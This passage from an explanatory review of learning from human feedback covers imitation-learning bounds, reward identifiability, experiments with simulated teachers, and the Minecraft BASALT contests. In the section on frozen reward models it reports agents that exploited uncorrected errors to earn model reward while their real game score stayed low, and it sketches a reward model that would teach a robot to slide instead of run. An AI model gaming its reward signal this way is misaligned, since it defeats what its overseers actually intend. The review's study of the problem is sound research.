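Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the most reward a rollout can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from. The formula doesn't include the length of the task. With a million candidate policies and 95 percent confidence, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of R, whether the task takes 400 steps or 40,000. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so this example only illustrates how the formula behaves.

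The proof counts whole rollouts instead of steps. A rollout is spoiled if the learner and the expert would disagree anywhere in it. A spoiled rollout loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most R times the chance of spoiling one. This chance is the same for the expert's rollouts as for the learner's, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the calculation doesn't need to account for distribution shift. Minimising the logarithmic loss also chooses the policy that makes the whole recorded rollouts most probable. The error of that fit shrinks in proportion to log |Π| / n, however long the rollouts are.

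The older bound remains correct for a given ε, but the two bounds grow at different rates as the task gets longer. If the task doubles to 800 steps and ε stays at 0.001, the older bound quadruples to 640. Under the new analysis, a 40 percent limit on spoiled rollouts still holds at 800 steps with the same number of demonstrations, so the bound only doubles to 320.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of learning from an expert can do better on every problem. They construct a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a mistake takes only one step to repair. Even a learner that can query the expert throughout training loses an amount proportional to T/n on this problem. DAgger may well be better on a particular task, but the task's length alone isn't a reason to prefer it.

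Foster and colleagues' result depends on several conditions, and human teaching makes most of them hard to meet. The learner must use one policy for every step, as nearly all current systems do. With a separate policy for each step, error again grows with the square of the number of steps, and DAgger regains its advantage. The policies the learner can choose from must also include the expert's. A Minecraft player remembers whether they have already poured the water, so no policy that sees only the current frame can match them. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not account for such mismatches.

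People also vary their actions, which adds a term proportional to √(σ²/n) to the bound, where σ² measures how much the expert's choices affect the reward they can expect. Walking round a lake to the left or to the right adds nothing to σ² if both ways are equally good, but photographing the waterfall sometimes from a ridge and sometimes from a ditch adds a lot. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the task's length, even with access to the expert during training. Consistent demonstrators should therefore teach an agent more than the same number of erratic ones.

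### Why robots may be different

The counting argument fails when actions are continuous. A robot arm that should move 3 millimetres will move 3.001, so it disagrees with the expert at the first step and spoils every rollout. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a smooth one-dimensional function that a learner sees at n points without noise. The learner can predict the function with an error of about 1/n, but its chance of being exactly right at any other point is zero.

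What matters for a robot is therefore whether small errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which they don't, even though the tasks look harmless. Disturbances die away exponentially if nobody touches the controls, and they also die away under the expert's control. The expert's policy is smooth and has no randomness. Nevertheless, for any learner that produces a similarly simple policy from demonstrations alone, there is a task in the family on which the error is at least of the order of

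min(1.05^T × ε, cap)

where ε is now the error achievable on the expert's own data and the cap depends on how sharply the policy is allowed to bend. The factor 1.05^T passes a thousand after 142 steps, which is about seven seconds at 20 steps a second.

A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let x be an arm's distance from where it should be, and u the command sent to it (a different u from the one above). In one world, the next distance is 0.5x + u, and the expert sends u = −0.6x, which leaves −0.1x. In the other, the command acts in reverse, so the next distance is 0.5x − u, and the expert sends u = +0.6x, which again leaves −0.1x. Both worlds are stable without any command, and each expert does better than sending none. But the first expert's policy, used in the second world, turns x into 1.1x at every step, so an error of a millimetre grows to a metre in 73 steps.

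An expert who never strays from x = 0 produces the same recordings in both worlds, so the learner can't tell from them which way to correct. In this sketch, the learner could do nothing. The full construction adds dimensions in which doing nothing would imitate the expert poorly, so the learner has to choose a correction, which will be wrong in one of the worlds.

This is a worst case, and cloning may work better on ordinary robots. Foster and colleagues trained clones of a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and found that the clones' loss did not increase with the length of the task when rewards were put on a common scale. But in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of one of the hard systems, a standard clone did so badly that sending random commands eventually worked better.

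The negative result covers only learners that get no further interaction after the demonstrations, so it does not apply to corrections. It also does not apply when demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, in which case even plain cloning works. This suggests asking demonstrators to start from awkward positions, as a less laborious alternative to supervising the robot. More elaborate policies also helped in the simulation. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than the standard clone, and improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. However, if the system is unstable when left alone, no choice of policy trained only on the expert's rollouts can rule out exponential growth in error.

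### What comparisons leave undetermined

A choice between two videos has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. If a judge answers at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the limit falls to about 0.71 bits. Identifying one of a million candidate rewards therefore takes at least 20 comparisons from a perfect judge and 28 from the imperfect one, even if every pair is ideally chosen.

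A demonstration can carry much more information than the single bit in a comparison. If a policy gives pouring a probability of 1 in 1,680, seeing the player pour at a particular ledge provides 10.7 bits. But many of a demonstration's bits describe the player's route and mouse movements, which have little to do with what makes a waterfall good, while the bit in a comparison is directly about quality.

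Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons. They also analyse which differences between those rewards matter for the intended use.

Some ambiguity in a reward inferred from preferences is harmless, such as its absolute level, but some affects decisions. Suppose a judge always prefers a scenic waterfall to a plain one, and a plain one to none. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. The agent can either make a plain waterfall for certain or attempt a scenic one and end up with none half the time. The attempt is worth 5 on average under both rewards, so the agent should make the plain waterfall under the first and attempt the scenic one under the second.

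An inconsistent judge can resolve this. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a judge will pick the scenic waterfall over the plain one 73 percent of the time under the first reward function and 99.99 percent of the time under the second. The rate of inconsistency therefore shows how strongly people prefer one option, provided that they waver more when the options are closer in value. If they make mistakes because they are bored, the same calculation gives a misleading answer.

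### Coverage

The other gap in the data comes from behaviour that nobody compared. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, make this precise, drawing on results by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as whether the last frame shows a waterfall and how high the viewpoint is. Each comparison gives evidence only about features in which the two rollouts differ. Apart from the cost of any penalty for leaving the reference policy, the expected shortfall in reward after n comparisons is of the order of

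Λ √(d/n)

Λ is large if some feature, or some combination of features, rarely differs within a pair. (It is roughly one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the average matrix of squared feature differences.)

If the differences in two features are unrelated and both features differ by one unit in every pair, Λ is 1. If one of them, the viewpoint, differs in only one pair in a hundred, Λ is 10, and the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many comparisons. If the viewpoint never differs, the comparisons can't determine its weight. An agent trained on the resulting reward might then photograph every waterfall from a bad viewpoint, and more comparisons of the same sort wouldn't prevent it.

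The variety of the compared rollouts therefore matters as much as their number. One partial remedy is pessimism, which scores each behaviour at the low end of what the comparisons allow, so that the agent gets no credit for behaviour that people haven't judged. Nika and colleagues note that pessimism mitigates poor coverage in the setting that Zhu and colleagues study. The standard penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't remove the coverage problem for either reward models or direct preference optimisation.

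### Reward model or direct optimisation

Nika and colleagues' main question is whether it is better to learn a reward model first or to adjust the policy directly. They assume Bradley-Terry judges and an optimiser that always finds the best solution. The reward has d_R adjustable numbers and the policy has d_P. Leaving aside coverage and the cost of the penalty, the shortfalls are then of the order of

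- √(d_R/n) with a reward model
- d_P/(βn) with direct optimisation, where β is the strength of the penalty.

Lowering β increases the second expression, while raising it holds the policy closer to its starting point. The best compromise gives a shortfall of about √(d_P/n). Which shortfall is smaller therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. With 10,000 comparisons, a reward defined by 10 numbers and a policy defined by 1,000, the shortfall is about 0.03 for the first expression and 0.32 for the second, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

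For tasks with many steps, the reward is often simpler than the policy, which favours learning a reward model. Recognising a waterfall, for example, takes less knowledge than finding a ledge and building one. Direct optimisation can do better if the reward model is too crude to represent what people want. More comparisons can't remove the resulting error, whereas direct optimisation can reduce its corresponding error by adjusting β, as long as the policy network can represent the best penalised policy.

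Assuming a perfect optimiser is generous for an agent in Minecraft, because it gives the reward-model approach the best policy for the learned reward without counting the effort of finding it. Nika and colleagues also analyse an approximate optimiser, but not the problem of discovering rare actions. Their result is better evidence about how many comparisons each method needs than about how much computing or robot time it needs.

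### One formula for all three signals

The analyses so far treat each signal separately. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that nearly everything a teacher does is a choice from a set of options, and that better options are more likely:

P(c) = exp(k r(c)) / Σ exp(k r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set C. The reward r(c) is the expected total reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and k measures the teacher's reliability. At k = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and when k is large they nearly always choose the best option.

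The signals then differ in their option set, C. For a comparison, C contains two rollouts, and setting k to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula. For a demonstration, C contains every rollout the person could have produced, and the formula becomes the maximum-entropy rule. For a physical push, C contains every push the person could have made, including no push at all, and each stands for the path the arm would then follow. In a takeover, the person chooses first whether to step in and then which of the available actions to take.

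Suppose photographs from a ditch, a riverbank and a ridge are worth 0, 1 and 2, and k is 1. A judge comparing the riverbank with the ditch prefers the riverbank 73 percent of the time. A demonstrator choosing among all three viewpoints picks the ridge 67 percent of the time, the riverbank 24 percent and the ditch 9 percent. A learner can therefore use both types of data to estimate the same three rewards.

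A learner can infer the wrong preferences if it is wrong about C, the set of options open to the demonstrators. If they don't have time to climb to the ridge, 73 percent of them will photograph the waterfall from the riverbank and 27 percent from the ditch. A learner that thinks the ridge was available will conclude that people dislike it, even though it is the best viewpoint, and more demonstrations will make the learner more certain. This error is likely whenever the controls are clumsy or time is short, because what people demonstrate then depends on their limits as well as their preferences. A comparison is less prone to it because the judge sees both options on the screen.

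A wrong value of k distorts the size of the estimated rewards and can distort the learner's confidence. In data of one type, only the product k × r affects the probabilities, so assuming that k is twice its true value halves the estimated rewards but leaves their order unchanged. The agent may then stay too close to its reference policy, because the penalty for departing from it is now large compared with the rewards. Too high a k also makes the learner overconfident when it compares competing explanations. For example, a learner might have to decide whether the riverbank or the ditch is the better viewpoint by one unit of reward, after seeing the riverbank chosen seven times out of ten. If k is 1, the evidence favors the riverbank by 55 to 1, but if the learner assumes that k is 5, it favors the riverbank by about 485 million to 1.

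This matters most when the learner combines signals. If people judge carefully but demonstrate clumsily, using a single value of k for both gives the demonstrations too much weight. The formula puts different signals on one scale, but someone still has to measure how reliable each teacher is at each job.

### Demonstrations of 45 actions, comparisons of 50

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives a small numerical example of how coverage and option sets interact. An agent chooses once among 50 actions. The 2,000 demonstrations include only the first 45 actions, while the comparisons cover all 50, with 200 comparisons for each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

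The usual sequence clones the demonstrations, then improves the cloned policy using a reward model and a penalty for moving away from that policy. Cloning gives the five undemonstrated actions zero probability. The second step only multiplies the cloned policy's probabilities, so those actions stay at zero regardless of the comparisons, and the probability they would otherwise have had goes to the other 45 actions.

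Li and colleagues instead fit one set of rewards to both datasets at once. In this simple setting, with the penalty strength set to 1, the probability p of action i satisfies

p(i) = (D(i) + W(i)) / (D + Σ m / (p(i) + p(j)))

D(i) is the number of demonstrations of action i, W(i) is the number of comparisons it won, D is the total number of demonstrations, and m is the number of comparisons per pair. The sum runs over the 49 other actions j. An action that nobody demonstrated can now gain probability by winning comparisons. Averaging over 100 random repeats, Li and colleagues found that the usual sequence gave the demonstrated actions too much probability and that the joint method did not.

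The effect is small in this case. The true rewards all lie between 0.193 and 0.200, so the right policy gives every action a probability close to 2 percent. The usual sequence gives each demonstrated action about 2.2 percent and the other five nothing. The agent loses almost no reward, because those five are no better than the actions it keeps. The loss would be serious if one of the five were the only good action.

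The comparisons also outnumber the demonstrations by 245,000 to 2,000. When the wins match their expected number, the joint formula gives each undemonstrated action about 1.97 percent, very near the truth. With only two comparisons for each pair, or 2,450 in total, it gives them about 0.9 percent each. The joint method still assumes that the demonstrators could have picked any of the 50 actions, so it counts an action's absence from the demonstrations as evidence against that action. If they never had access to the last five, the assumed option set is wrong in the same way as for the ridge. A learner with this information would place those five using the comparisons alone.

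## Experiments with simulated teachers

The mathematical results describe worst cases and idealised teachers. To see how the signals compare when a neural network learns an actual task, researchers often replace the human teacher with a program. They pick a task that does have a programmable reward, such as making the simulated robot Half Cheetah run forward, and hide the reward from the agent. The program uses the hidden reward to produce feedback, the agent learns from it, and the researchers score the trained agent on the hidden reward.

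To compare two clips, the program adds up the hidden reward in each and picks the higher total. To produce a demonstration, it records the behavior of a policy trained on the hidden reward with reinforcement learning. This makes large experiments practical. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' judges, 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours, and a careful study needs several such datasets for each task.

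A drawback of simulated teachers is that the researcher decides how they behave, including what mistakes they make. The method also works only for tasks with a programmable reward, which don't need a human teacher. Simulating a judge for MakeWaterfall would require writing a reward function, and the task was chosen because it lacks one.

### Six types of feedback from one hidden reward

The widest comparison is *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, which covers ten environments: six simulated robots that run, hop or swim, one robot arm, and three driving tasks. For each environment, the researchers trained expert policies on the hidden reward and saved copies at different stages of training. They cut the copies' play into 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, which range from flailing to near-expert movement. A program then turned the segments into feedback:

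- For a comparison, it preferred the segment with the higher total reward and skipped pairs that were nearly tied.
- For a correction, it reset the simulator to the start of a segment, let four experts play from there, and kept the best attempt if it beat the original.
- For a demonstration, it used the same expert attempt without the original.
- For a rating, it scored a segment from 1 to 10.
- For a description, it grouped similar situations and actions and gave each group its average reward. A sixth type compared two such groups.

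A correction here is an edit to a finished rollout, so the experiment doesn't test takeovers. Demonstrations and corrections use the same expert recordings, so they differ only in what the reward model learns to rank below the expert, which is random behaviour for a demonstration and the agent's own attempt for a correction.

The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback and an agent on each reward model. The two descriptive types generally did best, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer. It is hard to imagine a person giving descriptive feedback such as the average reward of a cluster of joint angles and speeds, however. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the environments, but comparisons still did relatively well with fewer labels. In a preliminary trial of five types on Half Cheetah, corrections did worst. Agents trained on some types of feedback matched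 the experts in three environments, but in Swimmer and Ant the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

These results are weak evidence of which human teacher would do best. The demonstrations and corrections came from policies that had practised on the hidden reward, for one or two million steps with most of the robots, and the program kept the best of four attempts. A person controlling six joints at once would do far worse. However, the simulated judge made no mistakes, while the experts were imperfect. The five experts trained for the Walker2d robot scored between 3,098 and 5,860. Comparisons also had an unusual advantage because the judge saw near-expert clips from the start. Normally a judge sees such clips only after the agent has improved.

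As a baseline, the researchers trained policies by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations, about 500,000 pairs per environment. The cloned networks had two layers of 32 units, while the experts they copied had layers up to eight times as wide. Foster and colleagues' favourable result for cloning assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which a network this small may be unable to do. The baseline is therefore a weak test of what cloning could do with the same demonstrations.

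### Accurate reward models and good agents

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* found only a weak relationship between how closely a reward model tracks the hidden reward and how well the agent trained on it performs. In Ant, the reward models tracked the hidden reward closely, but the agents did poorly. In Humanoid, the agents performed nearly as well as the experts, although their reward models tracked the hidden reward less closely, especially the one trained on demonstrations.

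For example, suppose four ways of running are worth 0, 3, 6 and 10 points, and a reward model scores them 3, 1, 0 and 4. The correlation is only about 0.2, but an agent that maximises the model's score chooses the best one. Another model might score all four perfectly but give 12 points to sliding along on the robot's back, which appears in none of the clips. That model would pass any test on the recorded data, but an agent trained with it would learn to slide instead of run.

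*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations or edits do, because a teacher can compare any two rollouts, while a demonstration or an edit constrains only rollouts that share a starting state. In the experiment, reward models trained on comparisons did track the hidden reward better than those trained on demonstrations or corrections. But the agents trained on the comparison-based reward models were not reliably better, so a proof that comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward does not establish that they produce better agents.

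### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments set the pattern for this research. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons from a program performed nearly as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, and with 1,400 comparisons they performed slightly better. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With thousands of labels, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and Beam Rider but did not match it in Breakout or Space Invaders. Labels from people were usually somewhat less useful than the same number from the program.

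A person taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a behaviour for which there was no reward by comparing about 900 pairs of clips of the robot in under an hour. The robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons. The agent first imitated recorded games, then improved using a reward model trained on comparisons. It beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. It also did better than an agent trained on comparisons alone, especially in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player acting at random almost never scores, so a judge has little basis for preferring one attempt over another.

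In the most useful experiment, a new agent was trained from scratch on a frozen reward model taken from the end of a successful run. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent earned plenty of reward from the model while its real score stayed low. New comparisons had kept correcting the model during the original run, but the new agent took a different route through the game and found errors that nobody had corrected.

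*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trained every agent on a frozen reward model. This makes the feedback types easier to compare, but it leaves out the repeated judging that makes preference comparisons work in practice. That omission may partly explain why preference comparisons looked unremarkable there and why accurate reward models sometimes produced poor agents.

### Learning from several signals at once

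The simplest way to combine feedback types is to train a reward model on each and average their scores. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* did this with all six types, after putting the scores on a common scale. The average matched the best single type on Half Cheetah, but on Walker2d it did no better than a typical single type. Leaving out corrections, a weak type, helped. In preliminary trials on Half Cheetah, every pair of the other types did better than either type alone.

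In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging mixes rewards with different scales and shapes. Their system fits a single reward to all the data, much as Jeon and colleagues proposed, with a separate formula for each type of feedback. Besides comparisons and demonstrations, it learns from ratings and from stops, in which the teacher halts an attempt that has gone badly enough. A stop is like a takeover, except that the teacher doesn't demonstrate what to do next.

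The scores below are on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward.

| Environment | Comparisons / demonstrations given | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations alone | All four types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 64 / 1 | 59 | 80 | 100 |
| Grid with a rare reward | 64 / 1 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 64 / 1 | 78 | 47 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 256 / 4 | 74 | 100 | 98 |
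| CartPole | 256 / 4 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 256 / 32 | 48 | 116 | 94 |

One demonstration beat 64 comparisons on two of the three grids but did much worse on the third, which had a trap, probably because an expert who avoids the trap never shows the learner that it is bad. Baur and colleagues observe the same pattern in the rewards their system inferred. Demonstrations produced confident estimates along the expert's path but little information elsewhere, while comparisons gave information about more squares but could lead the system to overvalue those that agents often pass through.

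Fitting one reward jointly also worked much better than averaging. It scored 100 on the cliff grid, where averaging scored 55, and 94 on Lunar Lander, where averaging scored 60.

The last column of the table overstates the value of combining feedback types, because the agents in that column received all the feedback that the other agents received separately. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test with the total number of labels held fixed. Combinations still matched or beat the best single type on the control tasks. On the grids, using all the labels for one informative type was often better.

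*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) also fits one reward to all the data, but uses rankings. The reward model learns to rank good demonstrations above what the agent currently does and bad demonstrations below it. If the teacher has ranked the demonstrations, the model learns those rankings too. Comparisons add more ranked pairs. The whole dataset stays in use throughout training, and the demonstrations remain a target for the agent to match.

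The simulated judges in this experiment were inconsistent when two clips were close in value. To produce the bad demonstrations, the researchers trained agents to minimize the hidden reward. Each figure below is the average hidden reward over 16 runs, excluding a few extreme runs for Cliff Walking. The mixtures split the budget between the feedback types.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
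| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations, learned together | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| Good demonstrations first, then comparisons (older method) | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

The first two rows don't show which signal is better, because Brown and colleagues chose the number of labels so that each type would do moderately well by itself. But agents trained on comparisons clearly failed in Cliff Walking. The agent loses a point for every step before it reaches the goal, and an attempt lasts 250 steps, so a score of −252 means that these agents almost never reached the goal, even though the simulated judge gave credit for getting closer.

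Mixing comparisons with good demonstrations was always at or near the best result, but where it beat demonstrations alone, the margin was small. On Half Cheetah the difference was 630 points, with standard errors of 386 and 555. Bad demonstrations helped in Cliff Walking, where there is a specific disaster to avoid, but did harm on both walking robots. A robot learns little about the best way to run from seeing the worst, and the bad demonstrations used up budget that could have gone to good ones.

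The most surprising result is in the last row, where the older method learns a reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and then refines it on comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning alone, with twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons, did better in all four environments. On Ant, for example, it scored 1,780 instead of −766. Brown and colleagues warn that a reward model can forget what it learned from demonstrations once training moves on to comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues' agent kept practising on its demonstrations throughout, which may be why a similar order of training worked for them. Starting with imitation isn't necessarily a mistake, but the demonstrations should stay in use after the comparisons arrive.

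### Mistaken labels and cheaper ones

The effect of wrong comparisons depends on which pairs the teacher gets wrong. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* added random noise to the hidden reward before the program compared the segments, so most of the errors fell on pairs that were nearly tied. The reward models became less accurate, particularly those trained on ratings and comparisons, but the agents often did about as well as they did without noise. Moderate noise sometimes helped, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

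Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested more kinds of imperfect judge in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons. Some of their simulated judges were inconsistent when two clips were close in quality, some gave more weight to the end of a clip, and some skipped pairs in which both clips were poor. Others gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, however obvious the choice, and these errors seriously harmed learning.

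The loss function helps explain the difference, because a label changes the reward model more when the model gave that label a lower probability. When the model gives each option in a pair a 50 percent probability, a wrong label pushes on it with a strength of 0.5, and such errors push in each direction about equally often. When the model correctly gives one option a 99 percent probability, a wrong label pushes with a strength of 0.99, always away from the correct prediction. Careless errors on easy pairs should therefore do more harm than errors from real uncertainty about hard ones. Studies of human teachers are needed to find out which kind people make.

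Simulated errors in demonstrations are less convincing. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* added noise to the recorded positions and actions after the expert had finished, so the noise could not affect what the expert did next. When a real demonstrator slips, the mistake changes the next few seconds, and the recording may show a recovery or a fall.

Baur and colleagues instead made the teacher less reliable than the learner assumed. When all four types of feedback were available and the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable, the agent kept at least 90 percent of its score on the two grids they report in most detail. When the demonstrations were unreliable, it kept only 38 to 50 percent. Jeon and colleagues' formula predicts this danger of overestimating a teacher's reliability. The learner treats every action in a demonstration as evidence, so trusting the demonstration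 too much leads to errors in many places at once. Each grid also had only one demonstration, so the learner had no other to check it against.

Another line of work tries to use fewer human labels. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. Given a task description such as "open a door with a revolving joint", the vision-language model scores each frame of two clips and labels the clip with the higher total as the preferred one. The system then checks this label against the reward model it is training. It accepts the label if the two roughly agree, reverses it if they strongly disagree, and puts the cases in between in a pool, from which it selects some for a human to label. The human labels also help to tune the vision-language model.

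On five simulated robot-arm tasks with doors, drawers and windows, this system matched PEBBLE, an established method, with 1,000 human labels instead of 2,000. The vision-language model achieved almost nothing without human labels, even with its doubtful choices filtered out. After tuning on one task, such as closing a door, it needed 500 labels for a related one, such as closing a drawer, not counting the labels used for the first task.

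Ghosh and colleagues call these labels human feedback but don't report whether people or a program gave them. If a program did, the saving in human time is uncertain, because the system requests labels for pairs that are hard to judge, and a person may take longer on those and get more of them wrong. But the vision-language model dates from 2023, and a current one might well require fewer of these labels.

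### When the environment gives away the goal

When Shah and colleagues proposed the BASALT contest, they gave a reason to doubt much of this evidence. Researchers use Atari games and simulated robots to test reinforcement learning, and an agent can often work out what to do in them without a teacher. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, and so sees little that is new. Agents that seek only novelty therefore tend to score well without receiving any reward.

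In Hopper, the other example, an agent that received the same reward at every step (log 2, or about 0.69) scored 1,000, roughly a third of an expert's score. An attempt in Hopper ends when the robot falls, so any constant positive reward teaches it to stay up for as long as possible. The real reward includes a point for each upright step, and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, so an agent can earn 1,000 points by staying up, even though the constant reward contains no information about the task.

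The problem may be worse in Humanoid, where the robot gets five points for each upright step. Staying up for a full attempt earns 5,000 points, or 86 percent of the average score of the experts in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. An agent could come close to expert level by learning little from its reward model except not to fall. Humanoid is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can do well with an inaccurate reward model. The opposite case, Ant, is unaffected, because an environment that makes high scores easy can't explain why agents with accurate reward models did badly.

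Ending an episode when the robot falls can also distort the ranking of feedback types, because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a reward. The robot gains by staying up if the learned rewards happen to be positive, but by falling at once if they are negative. Some of the differences between feedback types on robots that can fall may therefore be due to the arbitrary reward level each model learned.

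Some experiments avoid this flaw. Christiano and colleagues noticed in 2017 that early endings reveal the task, so they replaced them with a penalty in the robot tasks and hid the end of each game from the Atari agents. Brown and colleagues gave every attempt a fixed length. Half Cheetah and Swimmer never end early, so early endings don't explain why demonstrations succeeded in Swimmer. Even these environments reveal the task in a subtler way, because there is often little else to do in them. For example, a simulated robot arm in front of a single drawer has few ways to affect anything except the drawer.

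The objection weakens the reported failures least, because a leak makes success easier. Agents exploited a frozen reward model, averaging lost much of the value of combined signals, and comparisons alone failed at Cliff Walking, even though the environments may have made these tasks easier. Claims about how few labels a method needs are much less secure. A thousand comparisons that teach a robot to open the only drawer in its environment might not be enough to teach a task in Minecraft, where an agent could do many other things.

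The Hopper robot could only have got the goal of doing a backflip from the person's choices, because nothing else about the task suggests it. But there was no hidden reward for backflips, so Christiano and colleagues had no score to report, and judging how good the backflips were would have taken more people.

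## Minecraft contests judged by people

In 2021 and 2022, the BASALT contests set four Minecraft tasks with no reward function and let contestants build their agents in almost any way. As with the Hopper robot's backflip, scoring the results required people to watch them, so the organisers paid judges to compare the agents. Because the judges were human and the tasks left room for taste, the contests avoid the main weaknesses of experiments with simulated teachers. However, each team chose its own method, so the rankings compare whole entries, and a team could do well for reasons unrelated to how people taught its agent.

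### Rules and ratings

Three of the tasks involve building something: a waterfall, an animal pen or a village house. In the fourth, FindCave, the agent has three minutes to find a natural cave and end the episode inside it.

Shah and colleagues' proposal for the contest calls the rules "no-holds-barred". Teams could write scripts, clone the supplied demonstrations, or use any other human feedback that a Minecraft player could learn to give in half an hour. To catch cheating, the organisers retrained the leading entries from the teams' code, using at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks together. The scores are for the agents the teams submitted, not the retrained ones.

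The organisers recorded every agent in the same set of test worlds. A judge watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and chose the better one or called a draw. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Microsoft uses for online games. TrueSkill represents each agent's skill as a bell curve whose mean is the best estimate and whose width shows the uncertainty. When a judge prefers agent A to agent B, A's mean rises and B's falls. The means move further if the result was surprising or the ratings were still uncertain. A draw pulls the means together.

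To combine the tasks, the organisers converted each agent's rating x on a task to

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

and averaged the four results. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task, so a score of zero is average for the field. The minimum of 1 matters when everybody does about equally badly. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it would turn a meaningless gap of 0.2 into a gap of 2, enough to decide the contest.

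### The three winners of 2021

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in the first year. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give these scores for the top three and for the organisers' own cloned agent:

| Entry | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Pen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 2.81 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
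| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Cloned agent | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues describe the agent they built as team KAIROS, which combined scripts with machine learning. They divided each task into steps and wrote a state machine, a program that selects the next step. The selection depended on what the agent was looking at, so people labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations to train a classifier to recognise such things as a cave, a wall too high to jump, or the edge of a mountain top. At one second per label, this would have taken about 23 hours. Another module estimated the agent's position by adding up its movements.

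In the waterfall task, a policy cloned from the demonstrators' movements climbed the mountain. Once the classifier detected a good spot, scripts emptied the bucket, walked the agent to a viewpoint and threw the snowball that marked the photograph. The scripts thus handled the rare, decisive actions that cloning tends to miss. This combination worked very well on the waterfall task but hardly at all on the other three, where KAIROS averaged −0.05, against −0.14 for the cloned agent.

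The obsidian team trained its agents by inverse Q-learning, a faster form of inverse reinforcement learning, using only demonstrations and the agents' own practice. A Q-value, Q(o, a), is the total future reward expected from taking action a after observing o. One network that outputs Q-values provides both a policy and a reward. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q(o, a). The reward for a step is the Q-value of the action minus the value of the situation that follows.

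Suppose an agent at a ledge has only two options: pouring, with a Q-value of 5, and walking on, with a Q-value of 3. It pours 88 percent of the time. If the situation after pouring has a value of 4, then pouring earned a reward of 1 (ignoring any discount for later rewards). Training adjusts the Q-values directly until they account for the demonstrations, so it doesn't have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem for every guess at the reward.

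Obsidian also gave its network a memory. According to Shah and colleagues, this let the agent stay near its new waterfall and end the episode there instead of walking off, which often determined whether it succeeded. The agent could still end episodes too early, so the team let it end one only when its probability of ending passed a threshold.

NotYourRL came closest to learning from preferences. It followed the method that Ibarz and colleagues had used on Atari games, with imitation first and then a reward model trained on comparisons of clips. But the team ran short of time and replaced the human judge with three rules:

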